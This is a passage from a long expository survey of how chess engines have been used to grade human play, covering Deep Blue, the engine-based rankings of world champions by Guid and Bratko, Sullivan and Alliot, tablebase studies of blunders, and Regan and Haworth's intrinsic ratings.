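By these figures, Deep Blue played better than Kasparov in 1996 but still lost 4–2. This mismatch comes mostly from game 1, where Deep Blue's rating was 3123 and Kasparov's was 2168. More than half of Kasparov's total error in that game came from one move in a position that was already bad. If the figures are simple averages of the six games, Kasparov averaged about 2760 in the other five and Deep Blue about 2630.

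Game 2 of the 1997 match shows how much such averages depend on what counts as a move. Before he resigned, Kasparov's average error was 0.091 and Deep Blue's was 0.096, although Deep Blue had dominated the game. Deep Blue's last two moves account for more than half of its total error, and without them its average would be 0.046. The normal calculation leaves out Kasparov's resignation because resigning isn't a move. When JBNielsen counted it as a blunder that allowed mate, Kasparov's average rose to 0.535 and his rating for the game dropped to 1026.

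### From one machine to everyone's grader

Tan's announcement about the drawn position was a rare public use of Deep Blue to judge a human decision. IBM had only one full-size machine, which relied on custom chips, and soon dismantled it. Kasparov asked for a ten-game rematch but never got one. A comment on Silver's 2015 article, signed Joel Benjamin, says that IBM had nothing to gain from another match and wanted to use the expensive hardware for something else.

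At the 1997 match, the commentators were already showing the audience evaluations by Fritz, a commercial program that ran on an ordinary PC. In the first game, its evaluations differed greatly from the experts' opinions and, reportedly, from Deep Blue's own evaluations.

Programs for ordinary computers reached Deep Blue's level within a few years. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in 2003. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2. These matches were also short, but no human has won a comparable match against a top engine since.

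Measuring engines against each other sped up their progress. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, tested each change to it in tens of thousands of games lasting three or four seconds each. Silver writes that other programmers dismissed this at first because such fast games contain poor moves. But if half the games are drawn, the standard error is about 2.4 rating points over 10,000 games, compared with about 100 over a six-game match. Silver estimates that engines gained 30 to 40 points a year before Rybka appeared in 2005–06, and that yearly gains of 80 to 100 were no longer unusual afterwards. He writes that by 2014 better software had added more than 700 points on equal hardware.

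Much of that progress came from searching more selectively. According to its logs, Deep Blue searched for 170 seconds on move 10 of game 1 and reached a depth of 11 plies. At 200 million positions a second, it would have searched about 34 billion. Komodo 8, running on a desktop computer, reached 22 plies after 1.2 billion positions. Depth figures from different engines are not equivalent, since Komodo skips most branches and Deep Blue extended many lines, but Komodo found improvements on several of Deep Blue's moves within minutes. Silver was confident that Komodo would beat Deep Blue even on a smartphone, though nobody could test this with a match.

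Stockfish appeared in 2008 as a free, open-source engine, so anyone could use it to check a game. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Stockfish added a neural network to its evaluation in 2020.

Engine rating lists now put Stockfish above 3600, while Kasparov's rating before the 1997 match was 2820. By Elo's formula, a player of his strength would score about one point in 90 games against it. That figure is only a rough guide, because the lists are based on games between engines, but another match isn't needed to show that Stockfish is stronger.

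## World chess champions ranked by Crafty, Rybka and Stockfish

Once strong chess programs ran on ordinary computers, researchers could use them to compare players who had never met. Ratings cannot do this, because they measure success against contemporaries. Jeff Sonas calculated historical ratings from tournament results back to 1840, and by his figures Wilhelm Steinitz was rated as high in April 1876 as recent champions have been. But Steinitz, who became the first official world champion in 1886, faced much weaker opponents than today's grandmasters do. In their 2006 study *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko instead used a chess program to grade the champions' moves. Bratko had earlier helped to devise the Bratko–Kopec test, which scored programs against human experts.

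### The 2006 study

Guid and Bratko used only world title matches, which gave them 1,397 games and more than 37,000 positions. They graded the moves with Crafty, an open-source program by Robert Hyatt, after changing one setting that had made it play defensively. Crafty searched every position to a depth of 12 plies, or 13 in the endgame, and followed any forcing moves beyond that depth so that it did not evaluate a position in the middle of an exchange. A fixed depth gives complicated positions more computing time and produces the same evaluations on every machine. The work took 36 computers more than ten days.

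The analysis started at move 12 of each game, partly because programs evaluated openings poorly. A player's score was the average difference between Crafty's evaluations of its own choice and of the move played. Moves were left out if both evaluations were more than two pawns from zero. A player who is winning easily often prefers a safe move to the strongest one, and a player who is losing may try a bad move that sets a trap. Both are sensible decisions, but counting them would make the player's score worse.

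Guid and Bratko also measured how complex each position was. They recorded Crafty's best move at every depth from 2 to 12 plies. Whenever the best move changed from one depth to the next, they added the gap between the evaluations of the best and second-best moves at the new depth to the position's complexity score. Guid's *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* (2010) lists Crafty's best moves for a position that Mikhail Tal faced in his 1961 title match against Mikhail Botvinnik. The best move was a bishop capture up to depth 7, then changed at each of the next five depths. If the gap had been 0.10 each time, the position's complexity would be 0.50. A position scores zero if the best move never changes. Switching between equally good moves also adds nothing, because neither would be a mistake.

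The table gives the results in pawns. The last column estimates each champion's average difference if all of them had faced equally complex positions.

| Champion | Average difference | Average complexity | Average difference at equal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 0.1008 | 0.2750 | 0.1110 |
| Kramnik | 0.1058 | 0.3225 | 0.1053 |
| Karpov | 0.1275 | 0.3094 | 0.1286 |
| Kasparov | 0.1292 | 0.3193 | 0.1303 |
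| Spassky | 0.1334 | 0.2946 | 0.1390 |
| Petrosian | 0.1343 | 0.2990 | 0.1361 |
| Lasker | 0.1370 | 0.3570 | 0.1384 |
| Fischer | 0.1383 | 0.3797 | 0.1365 |
| Alekhine | 0.1402 | 0.3528 | 0.1387 |
| Smyslov | 0.1403 | 0.3075 | 0.1461 |
| Tal | 0.1492 | 0.4029 | 0.1462 |
| Botvinnik | 0.1581 | 0.3176 | 0.1577 |
| Euwe | 0.1777 | 0.3546 | 0.1745 |
| Steinitz | 0.2300 | 0.4102 | 0.2219 |

José Raúl Capablanca, champion from 1921 to 1927, came first. He had the simplest positions, which fits his reputation for avoiding complications. The champions as a group made larger errors in more complex positions, so some of his lead came from the kind of game he played. To estimate how much, Guid and Bratko sorted each champion's moves into bands of complexity, calculated an average difference for each band, and weighted the bands by how often the champions as a group faced them. Capablanca's figure rises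 by a tenth, and Kramnik overtakes him by about half a centipawn. This estimate is less reliable than Capablanca's raw average because it gives extra weight to complicated positions, which he seldom reached. Steinitz had the most complex positions, but the adjustment lowers his score by only 0.008 and he stays last.

The small gaps in the middle of the table mean little, because a player's score varies a lot between matches. *Computers choose* (Guid and Bratko, 2006), a summary for chess players, gives Kramnik an average of 0.090 in his 2000 match against Kasparov and 0.122 in his 2006 match against Veselin Topalov, a larger difference than the gap between Capablanca and Karpov. Some averages also come from very few matches, since Capablanca played only two title matches and Fischer only one. When Guid repeated the analysis for his thesis at 12 plies throughout, without the extra ply in endgames,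 Fischer fell from eighth place to eleventh.

### Objections to the grader

Crafty had a rating of about 2620, lower than many of the champions it graded. In *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006), Søren Riis, a computer scientist and former competitive player, compared it to a tone-deaf judge of composers. He argued that the study showed only which champion played most like a 12-ply version of Crafty. By this measure, that version of Crafty would be the perfect player, with a score of zero. He expected it to rank stronger engines in reverse order of strength, since the strongest would play least like it.

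Guid and Bratko had already tested Crafty on games that stronger programs played against top humans. Deep Fritz scored 0.062, Hydra 0.074, Deep Blue 0.076, Deep Junior 0.087 and Fritz X3D 0.090. All five did better than any champion's overall average, so Crafty did not give players worse scores merely for being stronger. But each program's score came from only four to eight games, and the programs may have scored well partly because they chose moves in much the same way as Crafty.

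Riis also gave examples of great moves that Crafty misjudged at 12 plies. It deducted 0.41 pawns for a rook capture with which Fischer beat Bent Larsen, although only that move led to a clear win. It deducted more than two pawns for a crushing bishop move by Kasparov against Nigel Short and did not rank it among the twenty best moves.

A few mistakes like these would not change the ranking. The study has about 2,600 positions per champion on average, so a wrong penalty of two pawns adds less than 0.001 to a player's score. It would take 37 of them to account for the gap between Kasparov and Capablanca. Smaller misjudgements could still matter if Crafty made them more often about one player's style than another's, as Riis believed it did. He found several of Kasparov's moves that Crafty could not assess correctly, but none of Capablanca's that it completely misjudged.

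He also raised an objection that would apply even to a stronger engine. All moves that keep a draw are equal against perfect play, so the best practical choice among them depends on the opponent. A champion who steers into difficult positions may therefore lose a few centipawns per move by the engine's evaluation but win more games.

The adjustment for complexity doesn't answer this, as Matt Goddard pointed out in a letter published with Riis's review. An engine can measure how well a player handles complications, but the method gives no credit for choosing when to create or avoid them. In another letter, Peter Ballard asked what it would imply about the method if Capablanca had the lower average difference in his 1927 title match, which he lost to Alexander Alekhine after more than 30 games. It would at least show that a player can be more accurate on average and still lose the match, as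 Deep Blue did against Kasparov in 1996, by a later engine's evaluation.

### How a weaker engine can rank stronger players

Guid and Bratko replied with a small calculation. Suppose every position has one best move and n inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability p and the engine finds it with probability c. When either goes wrong, each inferior move is equally likely. The engine credits the player with the best move if both find it or if both make the same mistake, so the player's measured accuracy is

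p′ = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − c) / n.

If three players find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in positions with ten inferior moves, and the engine judging them finds it 70% of the time, the players score 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. These scores are all far too low, but they rank the players correctly, and being exactly as strong as the engine gives the third player no advantage.

The formula also implies that measured accuracy rises with true accuracy as long as c is greater than 1/(n + 1). With ten inferior moves, the engine only has to find the best move more than one time in eleven, the rate for choosing at random. A weaker engine brings the players' scores closer together, so it needs more positions to separate them.

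This argument assumes that the engine's mistakes are independent of the player's. Suppose the 80% player has a style like the engine's, so that the engine finds the best move in 80% of the positions where this player finds it, but in only 30% of those where the player misses it. The engine is still right 70% of the time overall, but the player gets credit in at least 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of positions, which is more than the better player's 63.3%.

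Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta's *Chess Performance Benchmarking* makes the same point with variances. It compares both the player and the weak engine with a better engine. The variance of the player's differences from the weak engine is then roughly the player's variance plus the weak engine's, minus twice the covariance, which measures how far the two go wrong together. If the errors are independent, the covariance is zero and the weak engine adds the same amount of noise to every player's score. If one player shares the engine's errors, that player's score looks better than it should. Guid's standard was that the computer must be "equally unfair" to everyone. This is a weaker requirement than being right, but calculations about accuracy alone cannot show that an engine meets it.

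### Other depths and other engines

Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) tested whether the ranking depended on search depth by having Crafty grade the champions at every depth from 2 to 12 plies. Crafty's playing strength varies greatly over this range. In 1982 Ken Thompson, who co-created the chess machine Belle, found that one more ply was worth over 200 rating points, although the gain shrinks as searches get deeper. Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz kept their places at every depth.

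The researchers also drew 100 random samples of 500 positions and ranked the champions on each sample at each depth. Capablanca had the best score in 95% of these combinations, so his lead is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of positions. However, resampling can't detect a systematic bias toward his style, because Crafty graded every sample.

The next study, Guid and Bratko's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, used Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, all stronger than Crafty. The engines graded Capablanca, Euwe, Steinitz and a control group of more than 20,000 positions from the other champions' games. At every search depth, all three engines ranked Capablanca first, followed by the control group, Euwe and Steinitz. Rybka 3 then graded all fourteen champions at depths up to 10 plies. Capablanca was again first and Kramnik second at almost every depth.

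Crafty had put Karpov ahead of Kasparov at all depths, but Rybka 3 put Kasparov ahead. In the 2006 study they were only 0.0017 apart, so a change of engine could easily reverse their order. Fischer also did significantly better with Rybka 3. Guid and Bratko thought an engine's style might affect the ranking to a limited extent. Regan and colleagues suggested that Rybka's programmers might have tuned its evaluation on Fischer's games. Programmers had long tuned engines on masters' games, as the Deep Thought team did, but nobody has shown that Rybka was tuned on Fischer's. Fischer's rank had also moved when Guid changed the endgame search by one ply, so a ranking based on a single title match may be unstable.

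Regan and colleagues accepted that the top and bottom of the ranking seemed secure, but saw no reason to treat the 12-ply order of the other players as definitive, since it changed with search depth. Guid and Bratko claim only slightly more, that the engines agree on who was better when two players' scores differ clearly and otherwise rate the players as similar.

The stability is surprising because engines disagree so much about individual positions. Guid and Bratko had ten engine versions search 12 plies to evaluate the position after White's 12th move in Emanuel Lasker's game against Capablanca at St Petersburg in 1914.

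| Engine | Evaluation in pawns |
|---|---|
| Crafty 19.19 | +0.20 |
| Chessmaster 10 | +0.15 |
| Zappa 1.1 | +0.13 |
| Crafty 20.14 | +0.08 |
| Fritz 11 | +0.07 |
| Deep Shredder 11 | 0.00 |
| Rybka 2.2n2 | −0.01 |
| Fritz 6 | −0.19 |
| Rybka 3 | −0.26 |
| Deep Shredder 10 | −0.35 |

The engines' evaluations range over 0.55 pawns, more than five times Capablanca's average difference, and those of two versions of Shredder are 0.35 apart. But a player's grade depends only on the gap between two evaluations by the same engine, so much of this error cancels, as it did when TD-Gammon compared backgammon plays.

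The size of the scores depends on the engine. Shredder's averages were close to Crafty's, but the two Rybkas' were considerably different. Averages also change with search depth. They fall at first as the engine finds better moves, but can rise again in deeper searches because evaluations of winning positions tend to grow. A score therefore has no absolute meaning. Kasparov's 0.129 measures only how far his choices were from Crafty's. Even a perfect player would have a positive score, because Crafty would rate some perfect moves below its own choice and could never rate any above it. In another of the letters on the 2006 study, Albert Silver took the 0.129 to mean that Crafty expected to gain a pawn on Kasparov every eight moves, which he called absurd.

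### Sullivan's analysis of whole careers

Charles Sullivan used far more games in *Who was the greatest chess player of all time?* (2011), which covers the champions' entire careers with 617,446 positions from 18,785 games. The analysis ran day and night for 15 months on twelve processor threads. A modified Crafty searched each position for six minutes, reaching an average depth of about 17, and then evaluated the move played at the same depth. A third search measured complexity.

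Sullivan converted each player's average difference into a percentage. Positions with a complexity of 30 on his scale produced an average difference of 0.11 pawns, so a player who averaged 0.08 on them was 27% better than the grandmaster average. He counted blunders separately. If a move seemed to lose at least 1.25 pawns, he checked it with the stronger Rybka, in some cases for 12 hours. He called it a blunder only if it lost more than 0.75 pawns and put the result of the game at risk.

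His rankings combine the two measures, and the winner depends on the length of the period:

- Fischer comes first over a player's best one, two, three, five and ten years. In his best ten years, 1963 to 1972, he made 4.14 blunders per thousand moves and was 23% better than average.
- Capablanca comes first over the best 15 years, with Smyslov second. Fischer ties for third, because his best 15 years include his teens.
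- Steinitz comes last in every list.

Fischer's rise from the middle of Guid and Bratko's ranking cannot be due mainly to the choice of engine, since both studies used Crafty. One reason is probably that Sullivan graded him over ten years instead of a single match. Another is that he faced weaker opponents, who set fewer problems. He scored 80% in those years, so most of his opponents were much weaker than a world champion. Sullivan also left drawn games out of his rankings. This favours a player who wins most of his decisive games, because the winner has usually made fewer serious errors than the loser.

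The search limits differed too. Guid and Bratko object that a six-minute search reaches a different depth in each position, and that errors measured at different depths are not comparable.

Sullivan's data also give reason to doubt that Capablanca's positions were unusually simple. Among the fourteen champions in both studies, Capablanca ranks seventh in complexity by Sullivan's measure and last by Guid and Bratko's, while Kasparov ranks second and eighth. Karpov has the lowest complexity on Sullivan's list. The studies covered different games and defined complexity differently, and it is unclear which difference matters more. Either way, it is uncertain how much Capablanca's score should be corrected.

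### Alliot's transition matrices

Jean-Marc Alliot, a computer scientist in Toulouse, tried to predict results from move quality. Friedel (2017) reports in *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* that Alliot ran Stockfish on a cluster of 640 processors and analysed more than two million positions from 26,000 games by world champions. He estimated how likely each player was to make an error of a given size in a given position, rather than averaging the errors.

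Alliot's model divides positions into bands by Stockfish's evaluation. Each player has a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that one move by that player takes the game from one band to another. Multiplying two players' matrices gives the probabilities for one move by each side, and repeating the multiplication until the game ends gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

A simplified version of the matrices has only three bands: winning for player A, level, and winning for player B. Suppose that in a level position A has a 1% chance on each move of making a losing mistake and B has a 2% chance, and that neither ever gives back a winning position. The probability that a level game is still level after one move each is 0.99 × 0.98, or 0.970. After 40 moves each, it is 0.970^40, or about 30%. A has won 47% of the time and lost 24%, for an expected score of 61.5%. The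 real matrices have more bands and allow players to give back an advantage.

The matrix weights an error by how much it changes the likely result, unlike the average difference. Alliot found that the predictions came very close to champions' actual match results and were more accurate than predictions from Elo ratings.

If each player is in his best year, the model predicts that Magnus Carlsen would beat Kramnik 52–48, Fischer 54–46 and Smyslov 57–43. Carlsen's lead is about 14 Elo points over Kramnik and 49 over Smyslov. Capablanca is not among the ten champions in Friedel's table, and Karpov is ninth, behind Alexander Khalifman, who won one of FIDE's knockout championships. Comparing best years favors players with long careers, who have more chances of an unusually good one.

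The model assumes that a player's error rates are the same against any opponent. But Smyslov's matrix comes from positions he faced against his contemporaries, and Carlsen might give him harder ones. Comparing the predictions with the results of games between champions tests this assumption only within an era.

### Opening preparation and other differences between eras

Modern grandmasters memorise opening moves that they have checked with engines, often well past move 12. Any such move that enters the average measures their preparation. Guid and Bratko's data include about 26 positions per game. If a champion with a true average of 0.125 played five moves per game from flawless preparation, the average would fall to 0.101, about Capablanca's score.

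Starting the analysis later in the game excludes more prepared moves but discards information. Sullivan began at move 16 and stopped at move 40. An unsigned study, *Analysis by Rybka 3 14ply*, varied the starting point by period, from move 12 for nineteenth-century games to move 15 for twenty-first-century games. Goddard thought no rule would be fair. Starting at move 20 would give more weight to players whose games were long. Starting where a published opening book ends would not work either, because a modern player's private preparation isn't in the book, and an early champion may have had to invent moves that are now in it.

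This bias favours recent players, so it can't explain why Capablanca came first in 2006. It may have helped Kramnik to second place, and it weakens Alliot's evidence for steady improvement. It is unlikely to explain Steinitz's last place, since he was also last in Sullivan's analysis, which began at move 16.

Thinking time, by contrast, has decreased. The unsigned study assumed four minutes per move for games before 1921 and three minutes for games since 1986. It estimated that halving a player's time lowers performance by about 120 rating points, based on matches in which champions played several strong opponents at once with clocks running. At that rate, the older players' extra minute was worth about 50 points, roughly Carlsen's lead over Smyslov in Alliot's model. The 120-point estimate is probably too high, because switching between games is also a handicap.

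Correcting for either effect would not settle whether the ranking should compare the champions' talent or the quality of their moves. Steinitz might have done far better with today's opening knowledge, but an engine can grade only the moves he made. Recent champions have also learned from engines, which has probably made their moves both better and more like those of the engine grading them. Frank Dixon, another of ChessBase's correspondents in 2006, suggested that Kramnik was the first champion to have trained with computers and that this partly explained his low error. Fischer, who is third in Alliot's ranking, won his title in 1972, when no program was strong enough to help him.

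## Human errors against endgame tablebases

The engines that graded the world champions also made mistakes, but nobody could count them because exact answers aren't available for most of the positions. For positions with only a few pieces, tablebases give exact answers, so researchers can count the mistakes of humans and engines without relying on an engine's judgement.

### Working backwards from checkmate

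To build a tablebase, a program lists every legal position for a fixed set of pieces, such as king and queen against king and rook. It first marks each checkmate as lost for the side to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a lost position, and as lost if every available move leads to a won position. It repeats this step until it can mark no more positions. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win.

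Each pass reaches one ply further from the end of the game. The blog post *can we solve chess one day* (2010) mentions a seven-piece ending in which one win takes 517 moves. That position was the last to be marked, in the 1,034th pass, after months of computing.

The program needs the smaller tables first because captures lead to positions with fewer pieces. It must also solve endings with fewer pawns before those with more, because promotions turn pawns into other pieces. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free tables for all seven-piece positions, as revoof announced on Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

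Eight pieces can form about 3.8 × 10^16 legal positions, roughly 90 times as many as seven. In February 2026 Lichess published a partial eight-piece table, which it describes in *Op1*. The table covers positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until something is captured, so Marc Bourzutschky could solve these positions without solving the rest. They make up only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in real games. The table takes up 63 TiB, and Lichess does not expect a complete eight-piece table soon.

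Tablebases have settled the analysis of some famous endings. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match, Kasparov could have drawn against Karpov with a bishop retreat to the corner. He missed it and lost, and analysts took about thirty years to establish that no other move would have drawn. In 1976 Tigran Petrosian drew a position against Viktor Korchnoi that he could have won.

Tablebases also store the distance to a win, either in moves to checkmate or in moves to the next capture or promotion. Some tablebase wins are draws under tournament rules, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The seven-piece tables on Lichess account for this rule.

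### Exact values in the bear-off

In backgammon, the same method works once the two sides have passed each other and are only bearing off. Suppose a player has one checker left, on the six point, and the opponent will certainly finish next turn. The player bears off with 27 of the 36 possible rolls, so the chance of winning is 75% and the equity, ignoring the cube, is +0.5. A program solves such simple positions first. For each larger position, it finds the best play for every roll and averages the results. Checkers never move backwards, so no position can recur and one pass through the positions is enough.

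Up to fifteen backgammon checkers can be arranged on six points in 54,264 ways, so two players have about 2.9 billion possible positions. Hugh Sconyers solved all of them in the early 1990s, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia's backgammon article. His database holds about 12 billion values, four for each position, with one calculated without the doubling cube and one for each of the three places the cube can be.

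The manual page for *makebearoff*, the program that builds GNU Backgammon's databases, describes a smaller exact table that covers up to eight checkers a side on six points and takes up 72 MB. For larger positions, GNU Backgammon can use a one-sided database, which lists each player's chances of finishing in one turn, two turns and so on. Comparing the two players' lists gives only an approximate chance of winning, because the lists are based on the same plays whatever the opponent's position, and a player who is behind may do better by playing for a lucky double.

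The blog post *one sided bearoff databases* (2012) compared this approximation with exact values for nine million positions. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.4 millipoints, and the largest was 26. Few of the rollouts in earlier sections were that accurate.

### Engines against exact answers

Haque, Wei and Müller used tablebases to measure the errors of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by self-play, as AlphaZero did. In *On the Road to Perfection?* (2022), they tested it on nine kinds of three- and four-piece ending, using every position where a wrong move could change the result. The engine chose a move in each position twice, once by taking its neural network's top-ranked move and once after a short search of 400 simulations. With the search, it made no mistakes in three-piece positions. The table gives its mistakes in four-piece positions.

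| Ending | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

Leela's network made a mistake in about one in 430 positions on its own, and in about one in 29,000 with search. In queen against rook, the mistakes that remained with search came in positions where the result was many moves away. The network was also less accurate when few positions were the same number of moves from the result, much as backgammon engines misjudge the back games they seldom play. In one position, two king moves won and a third drew. Leela chose the drawing move until it had run about 12,000 simulations,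 because its network overrated the position that followed.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to Stockfish 15.1 and some five-piece endings. Without search, Stockfish gave up the win in 1.5% of won positions and the draw in 1.7% of drawn ones, compared with 1.3% and 1.1% for Leela. The worst results came in drawn positions with a queen against a rook, where Stockfish lost 9.6% and Leela 4.6%. A 400-position search sharply reduced the mistakes in the four endings where it was tried. These rates probably overstate Stockfish's weakness, because the test capped its rating at 2850, and Stockfish limits its strength by sometimes choosing a worse move.

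Stockfish searches far more than 400 positions per move when it is used to grade a game, so its mistakes in simple endings should be very rare. The forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026) reports a test in which two copies of Stockfish, one with six-piece tablebases and one without, played 50,000 fast games. The copy with tablebases finished about one rating point ahead, within the margin of error.

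Mistakes are easier to find with eight pieces. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes a winning position for Black that an engine running at full speed rated as only slightly better for Black. None of these tests measures error rates in middlegames.

### What predicts a human blunder

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses tablebases to study human mistakes. It extracts every position with six pieces or fewer from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server (FICS) and about a million international tournament games. Removing positions that were already lost left 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 tournament decisions. The paper defines a blunder as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

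They measured a position's difficulty by its blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. In the ending from the first section, with White's king on e6 and pawn on e5 against a king on e8, White has four legal moves. Two win and two only draw, so the blunder potential is 0.5, which is the chance that a randomly chosen move is a blunder.

Real players do much better. If a player is k times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, and β is the blunder potential, the chance of a blunder is

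β / (k − (k − 1) × β).

The best-fitting k was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. With these values, the model predicts blunder rates of 6.3% for amateurs and 1.0% for tournament players at a blunder potential of 0.5, and 37.5% and 8.3% at 0.9. The true rate in the pawn ending is probably lower, since it is a standard textbook position.

Difficulty, measured by blunder potential, affected the blunder rate more than skill or time did. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased the blunder rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Tournament players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3. The two ratings come from different groups of players, but the amateurs had only three minutes a side, which should have put them at a disadvantage.

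The time a player had left barely affected the blunder rate until it fell to about ten seconds. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position, presumably because they were unsure what to do.

Anderson and colleagues then tested how well a computer could predict blunders. They chose 600,000 decisions, half of them blunders, so that random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

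| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Everything together | 75% |

The other measures of difficulty were based on positions one move further ahead. When only one move was sound, players blundered more often if the opponent would have found it hard to punish the mistake. When only one move was a blunder, players blundered less often if the mistake would have been hard to punish. The study does not explain this reversal.

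Skill matters even though ratings contributed little. By Elo's formula, a player with a 600-point advantage should score 0.97 per game. A small difference on each move is enough to produce that score because a game has many moves. The contribution of ratings also depends on how much each factor varied, and the positions ranged from very easy to very hard. When the researchers compared decisions in the same position, predictions based on ratings alone were 62% correct.

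These results support Guid and Bratko's attempt to correct the champions' scores for complexity, because a player's error rate depends heavily on the positions they face.

In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so there was no reason to give up the win deliberately. The study does not explain this, but it shows that an error in a single position can be poor evidence of weakness even when the tablebase's evaluation of the move is exact.

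### Two moves with the same value

The blunder formula also estimates how much moves with the same game value can differ in practice. Suppose a player can draw with either of two moves, each leaving the opponent with 20 legal replies. Two of those replies lose after the first move, and 18 lose after the second. An amateur opponent would choose a losing reply 0.7% of the time after the first move and 37.5% of the time after the second. Each such mistake gains the player half a point, so the second move is worth about 0.18 points more against an amateur and about 0.04 more against a tournament player.

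An engine that searches well enough rates every drawing move at 0.00. Blass (2026) complained about this in *Which engine is best in winning drawn tablebases endgames?* because, when using engines to review his own games, he wanted to know which drawing move offered better practical chances. Joerg Oster replied that nobody can win a drawn ending, and that an opponent who blunders it away is a different matter. Both are right, but Oster is judging the position, while Blass is judging moves against an opponent who might go wrong. The difference can show up in results, since *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports a reproducible skew in how humans score from positions that engines rate as equal.

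### Haworth's fallible players

Guy Haworth proposed a way to measure these practical differences. Haworth (2003), in *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, defined a series of imaginary players who choose their moves at random, but with better moves more likely. In the form given by Haworth, Regan and Di Fatta (2010), in *Performance and Prediction*, the chance of choosing a winning move is proportional to

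(1 + d)^(−c),

where d is the number of moves the win will still take afterwards and c is the player's competence. A player with c = 0 chooses at random, and as c grows the player comes closer to always choosing the quickest win. The table shows the choices of three such players who have winning moves that leave 9, 10 and 14 moves to go.

| Moves left after the choice | c = 0 | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
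| 9 | 33% | 71% | 87% |
| 10 | 33% | 27% | 13% |
| 14 | 33% | 1% | 0.03% |

The same rule can estimate a real player's competence. Haworth first treated every whole number from 0 to 50 as an equally likely value of c. After each move, he multiplied the probability of each value by the chance that a player of that competence would have made the move. If someone chooses the second-quickest win in the table, the probability of c = 10 relative to c = 20 roughly doubles.

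Haworth estimated the competence of the grandmaster Walter Browne in two games he played in 1978 against Belle, which was using Ken Thompson's new table for queen against rook. Browne had the queen and had to win within 50 moves, from positions that take 31 with perfect play. He failed in the first game. In the second he wasted 19 moves and captured the rook on move 50, the last one allowed. Haworth's estimate was around 20 for both games.

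Belle apparently chose at random whenever several moves would hold out equally long, and Haworth found that some of these moves were harder to play against than others. At one point in the second game, Browne had his king on c5 and queen on g6, and Belle had its king on e3 and rook on f4. Moving the rook to a4 or e4 would delay the loss equally against perfect play. Against a player with c below about 6, a4 was better, because White's winning replies to it were slower on average. Against a stronger player, e4 was better, because only White's best replies matter much. Belle played a4. At another point, moving the rook to f7 was better than f6 against players of every level, and Belle played f7.

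Belle made the better choice in only one of four such cases in that game. Haworth suggested that it might have drawn if it had chosen better in the others, since one extra move would have been enough. But he estimated that the better choices would have gained only about a quarter of a move on average, so Browne would probably still have won.

A much larger dataset supports the assumption that people find quick wins more easily. Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, studied 227 million decisions by experienced Lichess players in winning positions with six pieces or fewer. The players threw away the win 6% of the time. They were less likely to choose a winning move the longer it took to force mate, and more likely to choose a losing move if the opponent would need longer to force mate. In a separate experiment, nearly 4,000 players judged whether given moves won, drew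 or lost, and were less accurate when the mate was further away.

In the same data, game value only loosely predicts results between humans. Players who kept a theoretical win won 74% of the time, and those who gave it up still won 31% of the time. Mistakes are more common in hard positions and under time pressure, which probably explains some of that gap.

Haworth's rule cannot explain the positions where stronger players blunder more often, because in his model a higher c never makes a player more likely to give up a win. The rule uses only a move's result and its distance from the end, so it treats an obvious capture and an obscure king move alike if they win equally fast. It also needs a tablebase to supply d. Haworth, Regan and Di Fatta used engine evaluations instead, which let them estimate competence from ordinary games, but without an exact standard.

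## Intrinsic chess ratings: a statistical model of imperfect play

Haworth's competence figure describes how a player chooses moves, but it doesn't correspond to any rating that chess players use. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who is rated about 2400 at chess, worked with Haworth to address this in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011). Their model converts an engine's evaluations into the probability that a given player will choose each move. It can also be run in reverse to estimate a player's Elo rating from the moves alone.

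### From evaluations to probabilities

Regan and Haworth had their engine evaluate up to 50 legal moves in every position, not just its own choice and the move played, leaving out only those more than four pawns worse than the best. The other moves matter because they determine what kind of choice the player faced. Most players will find a move that is far better than the rest, but when five moves are almost equally good, each has about a 20% chance of being played, so picking the engine's top choice is little evidence of skill.

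Two numbers describe the player. Sensitivity, s, measures how well the player notices small differences in value, and a lower s is better. Consistency, c, measures how reliably the player avoids large mistakes, and a higher c is better. (It is not the c in Haworth's earlier rule.) For each move, δ is the gap in pawns between its evaluation and that of the best move, after an adjustment explained below. The model first calculates

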